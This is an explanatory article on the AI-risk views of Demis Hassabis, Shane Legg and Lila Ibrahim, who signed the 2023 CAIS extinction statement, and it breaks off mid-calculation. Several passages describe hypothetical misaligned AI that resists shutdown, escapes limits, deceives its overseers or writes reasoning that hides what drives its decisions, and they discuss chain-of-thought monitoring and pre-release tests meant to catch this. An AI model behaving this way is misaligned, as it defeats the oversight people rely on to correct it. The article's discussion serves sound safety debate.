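# The Google DeepMind leaders who signed the 2023 AI extinction statement: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim

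## The statement and the posts the three held in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence signed by several hundred researchers, executives and public figures. Three of the signatories helped run Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from London. Demis Hassabis was its chief executive, Shane Legg its cofounder and chief AGI scientist, and Lila Ibrahim its chief operating officer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. The three were warning about a technology that Google DeepMind was trying to build.

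The 22-word CAIS statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted experts and the public to know how many others shared that concern. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, tweeted that the idea came from David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, as Fung (2023) reported for CNN in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk*.

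CAIS confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day the statement was published, and Time later reported more than 500. CAIS had first shown the text to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The text then reached the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed.

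Hendrycks told Roose that he kept the statement to one sentence because a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and because he wanted to bring together experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and about what to do. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their worries only in private.

### What a signature commits a person to

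Someone who signs the CAIS statement accepts little more than that AI carries some risk of human extinction and that reducing this risk belongs among the world's priorities. The statement gives no date and no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can sign it, as can people who put it at one in two. Hendrycks said that nobody was attributing this kind of danger to ChatGPT or GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, an Associated Press story.

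The sentence also does not name a cause. Writers on AI risk usually separate misuse, harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system for bad ends, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A pandemic that terrorists design with a chatbot's help would be misuse. A system that resists its operators' attempts to switch it off, because that would frustrate its goal, would be misaligned. The phrase "extinction from AI" covers both. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), described CAIS's list of dangers as ranging from AI-designed chemical weapons to synthetic minds that escape human control. Krueger told the Associated Press that he was not committed to one kind of risk, though he thought extinction through AI systems that get out of control had historically been the most controversial.

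The statement mentions only extinction, which is slightly narrower than existential risk, the more common term in the field. Existential risk also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A person could think that kind of loss more likely than extinction and still sign the statement.

"Alongside" is the least precise word in the statement. A signer may mean that AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same short list. CAIS went further in the headline of its press release, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline is about the size of the risk, while the statement is about its priority, and even a fairly small chance of losing everyone might deserve a high priority. Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim signed the statement, so it would be a mistake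 to hold them to the headline.

The 22-word statement contains no policy proposal, such as a pause, licences or a treaty, but people read policy into it. Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture and had also signed, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that there was now an "explicit statement" from people in the industry that they wanted regulation. Some of them had called for regulation elsewhere, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who did so before the US Senate two weeks earlier. Evidence of what the three Google DeepMind leaders thought governments should do has to come from their other remarks.

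### How CAIS listed them

A 31 May 2023 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists all three, so none of them was a late addition. It lists Hassabis as "CEO, Google DeepMind" and Legg as "Chief AGI Scientist and Co-Founder, Google DeepMind", both under "AI Scientists", and Ibrahim as "COO, Google DeepMind", under "Other Notable Figures".

The labels reflect background more than rank. Altman is also under "Other Notable Figures", as is Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, while many junior researchers are listed as "AI Scientists". Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and a long research record, whereas Ibrahim built her career in engineering and management. Newspapers mostly named Hassabis, though Greenberg, writing for the news site Digit, named Ibrahim.

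CAIS did not specify, on the statement page or in the press release, whether the three signed for the company or for themselves. They probably signed as individuals, with their job titles as identification. Every signatory listed is a person, and CAIS printed an employer beside most names, including those of professors whose universities had plainly not endorsed the statement. Hassabis later described the decision to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, as one he had weighed himself. Still, the titles were a large part of why the statement drew attention, and CAIS advertised the support of "leaders of the major AI labs" in the first lines of its press release, so a chief executive's signature could not be entirely separate from the office.

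Other signatories from Google included James Manyika, its senior vice-president for research, technology and society, and Marian Rogers Croak, who led its centre for responsible AI. Others from Google DeepMind included David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo; Allan Dafoe, the governance lead; and Rohin Shah, the alignment lead.

### What their jobs were

Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis later recalled that many people at the time thought general AI was decades away. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which The Next Web called Google's biggest European acquisition up to then. By 2023 Suleyman had left to run another AI company, Inflection AI. He also signed the CAIS statement, so all three DeepMind founders are on the list.

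Ibrahim joined DeepMind in April 2018 as its first chief operating officer. In DeepMind's announcement, Hassabis wrote that she would work with him to "design, build and manage our next phase of growth". Her job was to run and expand the organisation, while Hassabis and Legg came from its research side. She had started at Intel as a microprocessor designer and assembly-language programmer, and later led its emerging-markets product group. She was then chief of staff to the investor John Doerr at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, and came to DeepMind from the online-education company Coursera, where she had also been chief operating officer.

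In May 2023 the three represented a newly merged company. On 20 April, forty days before the CAIS statement appeared, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that DeepMind would merge with the Brain team, Google's other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Competition drove the decision, at least in part. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race, and Pichai promised that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

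Hassabis told employees much the same in a note that Google DeepMind (2023) published that day. He wrote that AGI could drive one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history, that the merged unit would get there faster, and that it would need greater speed and simpler decision-making. He added that building such systems "safely and responsibly" would mean solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time. He did not mention extinction or catastrophe, as one would expect in a note about a reorganisation, but the note is useful context for the statement he signed six weeks later.

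The merger made Hassabis head of the combined unit, responsible for what Pichai called "our most capable and responsible general AI systems". Jeff Dean, who had cofounded the Brain team, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Legg's duties are less clear from the announcement, though his title, chief AGI scientist, suggests his subject. Hassabis named him as one of five people, including Dean and himself, who would choose the members of a new scientific board to oversee the unit's research.

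### The pause letter

The CAIS statement was the second big open letter on AI risk that spring. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

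None of the three Google DeepMind leaders seems to have signed the letter calling for a six-month halt. They are not among the first 237 names in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early list, which has the best-known people near the top. A blog is weak evidence on its own, and 237 names are a small part of the total. But the Associated Press reported that Google's leaders had declined to sign, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the letter lacked the support of executives from the major AI companies. Hassabis himself told Mallaby that he had not signed because a six-month halt would not help. He said the whole world, including China, would have to stop, and nobody could monitor it.

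The Future of Life Institute had replied to part of this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up and that only a handful of developers could train models of that size. It also guessed that the laboratories would privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. If only a few companies matter, monitoring seems more feasible than Hassabis suggested, but that doesn't settle who would have forced an unwilling company to stop.

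Some DeepMind researchers disagreed with their chief executive about the pause letter. Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar are on its early list of signatories, and all three later signed the CAIS statement. The institute admitted that pranksters had added false names to its letter before publication, but it vouched for those at the top of the list, which include these three.

Fortune (2023) observed that the CAIS statement attracted many leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter, and that it left out the contentious call for a pause. That omission probably explains much of the difference, since signing in March meant asking one's own company to stop work, while signing in May had no short-term consequences for a company. Legg later backed a text that did include a policy, the July 2026 appeal for US government help in building the means to slow AI development,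 as Notebookcheck reported.

### Marketing and distraction

Critics attacked the CAIS statement within hours, and many of them suspected a sales pitch. They reasoned that if a company's product might one day end the world, it must be very powerful, and customers and investors will want it. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already made this argument about Altman in March. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz added that social media companies had once asked for regulation and then helped to write it, and that AI executives might be doing the same. He also noted that CAIS had not been open about its funding. The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) raised the opposite suspicion, that many of those sounding the alarm were resisting any rules that might hurt their businesses.

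This objection has some force against Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim, who all worked for a company that sells AI, but much less against the statement as a whole. Hinton had left his job at Google so that he could speak freely, and many of the other signatories were philosophers, physicists and climate scientists with no AI product to sell. A commercial motive would be a reason to discount an executive's word and look for other evidence, but it would not make the risk any smaller.

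The other main complaint was about distraction. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information supply, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, made a similar case about surveillance and disinformation.

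Lazar, Howard and Narayanan gave the fullest version of this criticism in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories probably believed runaway AI was still some way off and would take a scientific advance nobody could foresee. Meanwhile, they said, AI was already doing harm. They also expected that a "rogue human" with an AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner, and that the rules the industry favoured would entrench the companies that proposed them. They argued that any executive who really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centres at once.

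A signatory can avoid the dilemma because the statement gives no date. One can believe that extinction is a real possibility in twenty years and that preparation ought to start now. The argument about a rogue human does not contradict the statement either, because misuse that led to extinction would also be "extinction from AI." Hendrycks addressed the remaining worry, about urgency, in remarks on Twitter that Fung quoted. He said that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He thought it would be just as reckless to ignore present harms as to attend only to them.

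Hendrycks is right that the two concerns are compatible in principle, but Bender was complaining about what happens in practice, when legislators have limited time and listen to the heads of the largest companies. Neither Bender's tweet nor Hendrycks's reply included data on whether talk of extinction displaces work on bias or surveillance, or brings new attention to AI regulation of every kind.

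## Demis Hassabis: what he has said about AI risk

Hassabis had publicly voiced worries about AI before he signed the CAIS statement. In TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (January 2023), a profile based on a November 2022 interview, he said that AI was "on the cusp" of being able to make tools that could deeply damage human civilisation. He advocated "not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to Facebook's old motto. He also compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise that their material is dangerous.

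Hassabis aimed the warning at his competitors. DeepMind merged with Google Brain three months later, and interviewers have asked him ever since how his caution fits with Google's hurry to compete.

### Why he signed

In July 2023, six weeks after the CAIS statement appeared, Nilay Patel, who hosts The Verge's Decoder podcast, asked Hassabis how he could sign a warning about AI while trying to win the market for it. Hassabis called this "a creative tension", according to Podchaser's transcript, and said that Google wanted to be both bold and responsible. By responsible he meant anticipating problems, unlike the social media companies, which discovered theirs some 15 years late.

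Hassabis said he signed because people should consider what AI systems might be able to do as they approached AGI. The systems of 2023 were nowhere near that point, and he didn't expect those of the next few years to be a concern either. He thought extinction was unlikely and didn't know when it might happen, though the sentence in which he called it unlikely has several false starts and shouldn't be given too much weight. He wanted researchers, governments and civil society to use the intervening time, mostly to develop better tests of what the strongest models can do, so that nobody would be starting work "on the eve" of the danger.

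Hassabis later told Mallaby that he had thought long and hard about signing, and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He said he signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk, which he associated with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. As Hassabis described it, LeCun reasoned that a safe way to build AI must exist and that people would therefore build it that way. Hassabis accepted that a safe way might exist, but said that nobody yet knew what it was, and that even if LeCun found it, half the world might build AI the wrong way.

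Hassabis thought the statement had worked, because anyone told that AI safety needed no debate could now point to signatories such as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and himself. By this account, he signed to help show that the subject deserved attention.

### The comparison with climate change

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reproduces part of the interview, where the dangers mentioned include help with making bioweapons and an existential threat from superintelligent systems. He said governments had taken too long to coordinate on the climate and must not repeat that delay with AI.

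Hassabis suggested starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. He described it as "a scientific and research agreement with reports", according to cur.at's copy of the article. This is a modest institution for an urgent problem, since the panel has no power over anyone's emissions and had existed for most of the delay he was complaining about. But he presented it only as a first step, and agreement on the science may well have to come before agreement on rules.

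### Two kinds of danger

By April 2025 Hassabis had settled on dividing AI risk into two kinds. When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked him for the worst case, he named bad actors who repurpose the technology and "AGI risk itself", which are roughly misuse and misalignment.

AI can be misused because a system that can find cures can also find toxins if somebody reverses its goal. The January 2023 profile had already mentioned researchers who showed that their drug-design system could easily be turned to making deadly chemicals. Hassabis wanted to give scientists access to such systems while keeping them from malicious individuals and rogue states, which he called a very hard conundrum. Openly released models make this harder, because anyone in the world can use them for anything.

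His other worry was control. As AI systems become more autonomous, he said, people will need to understand what these systems are doing and set limits that even a very capable, self-improving system cannot remove. He called this extremely difficult too.

Neither account ends in extinction. A toxin kills only the people it reaches, so misuse on that scale would probably need something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered virus, and even a terrible pandemic might leave survivors. For a loss of control to cause extinction, a system with the wrong goals would have to escape its limits, resist attempts to switch it off, and take over or destroy things that people need to live. Writers on AI risk have described such sequences at length, but Hassabis did not. When Perrigo objected that he had not described a worst case and asked again, Hassabis gave the example of toxins and then turned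 to the need for international standards.

Perrigo also asked whether AI systems would deceive people, seek power and escape control by default, or whether that was only a remote possibility. "The risks are unknown", Hassabis replied. He thought the right answer lay somewhere between the optimists and the pessimists, and that these systems might turn out to be easier to control than expected, though he still saw significant risk. As a chief executive speaking to a magazine, he had obvious reasons not to describe how AI might end humanity, but he may also have had no particular sequence of events in mind.

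### The probability he won't give

Hassabis declines to give a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. He told Mallaby that nobody has any idea of the percentage or the timescale, only that the chance is "nonzero". He gave the same answer in another interview, according to TeamDay's summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Part of his reasoning, he told Perrigo, is that when very smart people take opposite sides, the field doesn't yet know enough to quantify the risk.

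Hassabis's word "nonzero" could describe even a one-in-a-billion risk, but his other remarks narrow the range a little. He has called the risk significant, which rules out tiny probabilities, and he told Patel that he didn't think the outcome was likely, which presumably rules out large ones.

Hassabis is more willing to put a number on AGI than on an AI catastrophe. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, the moderator reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he said he was still on about the same timeline. AGI is as unprecedented as an AI catastrophe, so novelty alone can't explain why he estimates only one of them. A better defence would be that people can extrapolate from a long record of AI progress, but have no record of controlling systems that outdo them at everything.

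### Why he builds it anyway

Hassabis's case for building AGI starts with what the world would lose without it. He told Perrigo that AI might help cure perhaps all diseases and develop new sources of energy within ten years or so. His best evidence is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He described AI as "almost like the cavalry" and said he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something like it was on its way.

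He also cares who builds AGI first. On Decoder he called himself incredibly competitive and said that Google DeepMind wanted to be first and to do the work responsibly. The unstated premise is that somebody will build AGI anyway, so it should be somebody careful. Because a careful developer cannot control the others, he has consistently asked for international rules on how companies build and deploy these systems.

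However careful a company is, its progress gives every rival a reason to hurry, including the careless ones. Hassabis's question for LeCun, about what would stop half the world from building AI the wrong way, applies equally to a plan in which Google DeepMind builds it the right way. He has also shown little reluctance to compete. At Davos he credited Google DeepMind's return to the top of the rankings partly to recovering "the intensity and focus and the kind of startup mentality", and said it was getting used to putting its models into products more and more quickly.

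Hassabis described the AI race to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, as already insane. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), he also told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. He says that no company can fix this by itself, but that there is some hope while the leading developers are few and know one another.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Google could end the danger by stopping alone, but it does not show that Google's participation has reduced the danger. It also depends on a kind of cooperation that he doubts will come in time on climate change. He told Perrigo in their interview that he did not expect collective action on the climate to come quickly enough to matter, and that better technology would have to solve the problem. Agreement may be easier on AI because there are far fewer AI developers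 than polluters, but competition between the United States and China affects both problems.

### Slowing down

Hassabis doubted that anyone could monitor the six-month halt proposed in the March 2023 pause letter. He also told Mallaby that a pause might have made things worse, and asked him to imagine one that lasted ten years while chips and data centres kept improving. By the end, a programmer at home might own as much computing power as a data centre has today, and the world would depend on "random actors" instead of a few known companies.

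The argument is a good one against a long ban on training that doesn't restrict hardware. It is weak against a six-month ban, because chips would barely have changed in that time. It also wouldn't apply to a ban that covered advanced chips, though governments would find that even harder to agree on.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it would require coordination, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Amodei, who shared the stage and expected AGI sooner, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. But he thought an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries would be very hard to achieve, and wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China instead.

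Hassabis was confident that researchers could make AI technically safe if they had enough time and worked together. He was less sure that they would get that time and cooperation, because competing projects would make safety much harder. He rejected one argument for pessimism, raised by an audience member, that we see no aliens because their own technology destroyed them. He said that if AI had killed them, we ought to see the AIs.

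At the end of the session, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, suggested that everyone should hope AGI took longer. "I would prefer that", Hassabis said. She replied that the two men could do something about it.

### A standards body for the strongest models

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a body to test the most capable AI models before their release. His tone had become more urgent since January, when, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he dismissed Elon Musk's talk of the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, as "very premature". In July he wrote that humanity was standing in the foothills of the singularity and that AGI was probably only a few years away. He also wrote that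 people could manage the technical risks only if they gave themselves time, and that they were not doing so.

Events had helped his case. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the cyber risks AI had already created "warning shots", and said that within 18 months openly available models might have the same cyber abilities and much worse biological and nuclear ones. The month before, the US government had abruptly frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis described that as a bit of a wake-up call.

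His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI industry would provide most of the money, enough to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale testing. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, serving alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

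The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, wherever it was made and whether or not its developer released it openly. Weaker models would be exempt. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was involved. They would also test whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, try to deceive people or get around their safety limits. The body would at first consult the companies when writing its tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

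The findings would have no legal force at first. Companies would volunteer their models "up to 30 days before release", and models would have to pass the tests to enter the American market only after the tests had proved reliable. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gave the period as at least 30 days, which would be a stronger commitment. Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a company could submit a model a week before launch and still comply.

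Testing models before release is a reasonable defence against misuse, since outsiders mostly cannot misuse a model they can't get. It does less to prevent a loss of control, because a developer could train a dangerous system and use it inside the company, perhaps to build the next one, without ever releasing it. Kahn made a similar point about governments, which could build military models that never go on sale. Only one provision covers development itself, and it would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary". Hassabis did not specify who would decide that or what would happen to a laboratory that refused. But the body was at least a possible answer to his 2023 question about who would monitor a pause.

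Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, Altman called it thoughtful, and Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes technology regulation but preferred the proposal to direct government control. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar body.

Critics objected to the conflict of interest, and the technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". FINRA itself has a mixed record. One consultancy found that in its first year with the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on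 regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei preferred a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block a model from the first day. Amodei's version would be stronger, but Hassabis's was probably easier to get from an administration that had repeatedly ruled out licensing AI. Hassabis hoped to see the body at work before the end of 2026.

### From chief executive to chair

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after publishing the proposal, Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind, the post he held when he signed the CAIS statement. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

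In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to free Hassabis for larger questions. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt close and that he was handing over daily operations to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture" and to influence what came next. Pichai said that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements and that the two had long been discussing such a role.

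The press focused more on Google's difficulties. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months late, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new systems. It also reported that several leading researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competitors. Jeff Dean announced his departure the same day. In Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), three current employees and one former employee described delays, departures and an internal fight over defence contracts. The former employee said that Hassabis was rarely seen in the part of the London office where people worked on Gemini.

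These accounts are anonymous, but they don't conflict much with the official one. Hassabis wrote in his note that Koray Kavukcuoglu and other leaders were in charge of the Gemini models, "as they have been for a while". The change could have benefited both Hassabis, if he wanted to spend his time on AGI policy and medicine, and the company, if it wanted its models out sooner.

Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the unit, including the development of Gemini, and reports directly to Pichai, while Hassabis serves as an adviser. In January, Hassabis said that a slower pace would be better for the world. Pichai told the staff "We have to accelerate all this work" in his August message announcing Hassabis's new role.

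## Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim: forecasts, worries and reasons

Hassabis will estimate when AGI might arrive, but not how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Legg attempted both estimates about twelve years before he signed the CAIS statement.

### Legg's answers in 2011

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began asking researchers about the dangers of AI for the *Interview series on risks from AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members were already arguing about the subject. Legg, who had cofounded DeepMind the year before, replied by email.

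Kruel asked Legg for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

Kruel also asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He wrote of the one-year case, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

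That range is easy to misquote. It covers only the period just after human-level AI arrives, and it may also be conditional on somebody building AI badly, as in Kruel's question. Legg's wording fits either reading, but if he meant the conditional one, his overall estimate of the chance of extinction would have been lower.

Legg was clearer about how he ranked the risks. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. The CAIS statement places AI alongside pandemics, so Legg's view in 2011 was already slightly stronger than the one he signed in 2023. Unlike Hassabis, he doesn't seem to have said publicly why he signed, but these answers explain most of it.

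Legg thought work on AI risk needed much more money, but he saw the main obstacle as cultural, because few people expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also worried that once people did expect it, large companies or governments might start to "secretly panic", which could lead to an arms race.

### The 2028 forecast

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had settled on the date more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he took two claims from the book: computing power would grow exponentially for at least a few decades, and so would the amount of data in the world. Algorithms that could use more of both would therefore become more valuable, and better algorithms would in turn attract more investment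 in computers and data. Legg worked out that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to follow. By 2023 he thought models were being trained on that much data.

Legg told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and said he would reply that he had given it a 50% chance.

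The number has stayed the same since 2011, but what it refers to has changed. Kruel had asked about "human-level machine intelligence", and Legg replied that "human level" was a rather vague term. With Patel, he defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can, and possibly more. In December 2025, on Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

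It is only roughly true that Legg has been predicting AGI by 2028 since 2011, because it's unclear what he meant in 2011. If he meant AI with an ordinary person's abilities, his forecast hasn't changed, but if he meant AI that can do everything human minds can do, it has slipped by several years. The definition he gave Patel is close to minimal AGI, which favours the first reading. However, TIME's profile from the same year described AGI as able to do practically any cognitive task a human can, which is closer to full AGI.

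In 2011 Legg was spreading his 50% probability of AGI over 17 years. Most of those years then passed without AGI, which on its own should have lowered the figure. He kept it at 50%, so the progress he saw in the meantime must have made him more confident about the years that remained.

Legg has also said how he would decide whether AGI had arrived. He would first want AI to match typical human performance on a very broad set of tests, because no single benchmark could show that it had no gaps. He would then want a deliberate search for anything people can do that the AI can't. In the version he described in December 2025, teams would search for months with full access to every detail of the system, and he would say that AGI had arrived only if they found nothing.

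### Aligning AI instead of containing it

In 2011 Kruel asked whether people needed to work out how to make AI safe before building it. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he thought an abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. By 2023 he had large language models as something concrete to analyse, and he was leading DeepMind's technical team on AGI safety. He co-wrote the company's April 2025 paper on the subject.

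Legg told Patel that trying to contain or limit a really powerful system was "probably not a winning strategy", because it would be too capable. He thinks developers would instead have to align it, which to him means making it deeply ethical from the start. Hassabis has talked about setting limits that even a self-improving system could not remove. The two approaches are compatible, but Legg seems to have less confidence in limits.

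Legg's proposal starts from how people make hard ethical decisions. A sensible person calms down, lists the options, thinks through what each would lead to and judges the results against their values. A language model of 2023, Legg said, was instead "blurting out the first thing". He compared this to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. The usual training methods reward a model for answers that people or other models rate highly, which improves its immediate responses. Legg thought this helped but was unlikely to be robust, and compared it to training yourself out of a bad habit.

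He wanted to add a System 2, or slow and deliberate thinking. The AI would reason step by step, using a good model of the world to predict the consequences of each option, assessing each by the ethical principles people had given it, and then taking the most ethical. Before release, people would question it at length to make sure it understood ethics at least as well as a good ethicist. After release, they would keep checking its decisions and the reasoning behind them. He said that choosing the principles was a job for society, not a technical problem. That December, in *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) said that a safe AGI must be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. He called the plan "the obvious thing" and asked his audience to tell him why it was a terrible idea.

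Patel had already raised the main objection, which is that a very capable AI could understand human ethics perfectly well and still care about something else. Few people worry that it will fail to understand. Patel said that a model that has read Mao understands Maoist ethics too, and asked what makes it follow the principles its developers prefer. Legg answered that developers must specify the principles and then check that the system follows them. He also thought that a system that made every decision ethically would preserve its values, because undermining them would be inconsistent. That's plausible, but a system with bad values would have the same reason to preserve them.

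When Patel asked whether rewarding a model for seeming ethical might teach it to deceive, Legg agreed that reinforcement was dangerous in some ways and said it was more robust to check the model's reasoning. This depends heavily on the assumption that the reasoning people can read is what produces the decision. If a model can write an admirable argument while something else determines what it does, the people checking will approve the argument and miss the problem.

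Two of Legg's colleagues, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, have since become worried about this. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, they argued that reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, lets people watch for scheming and deception, and that developers must try to keep this possible. They were worried that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become less readable, and suggested that competition could weaken companies' incentive to do better. They still thought that developers could build more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

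Legg was fairly optimistic in 2023, telling TIME, "I have a feeling this is doable." He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists had failed to update their views. He was probably right about understanding, since language models discuss ethics fluently. But Patel had asked whether a model would act on what it understands, and fluency is weak evidence that it would.

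Legg helped to build AI even though he considered it the century's greatest risk. When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for AI's capabilities, Legg said he didn't know. DeepMind had always had an AGI safety group, which he thought had given the field some credibility when it was hard to hire anyone for it. The first person they hired, in about 2013, was willing to work on safety only part-time because he feared for his career. Legg accepted that DeepMind had also accelerated capabilities, "maybe" by a bit, though he thought others would have made many of the same discoveries before long. This is a more modest defence than founders of AI companies usually offer, and Legg himself said it was hard to test.

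### Putting the 50% and the 70% together

In the 2023 TIME profile, Legg gave a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the alignment problem by 2028. He meant making powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend, and so preventing a catastrophe caused by a system that develops harmful goals. The calculation below combines this figure with his 50% chance of AGI by the same year, but it is not Legg's own.

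The chance that the problem remains unsolved in 2028 is 100% minus 70%, or 30%. If the arrival of AGI and the solution of the problem are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the other, the chance of having AGI without a solution is

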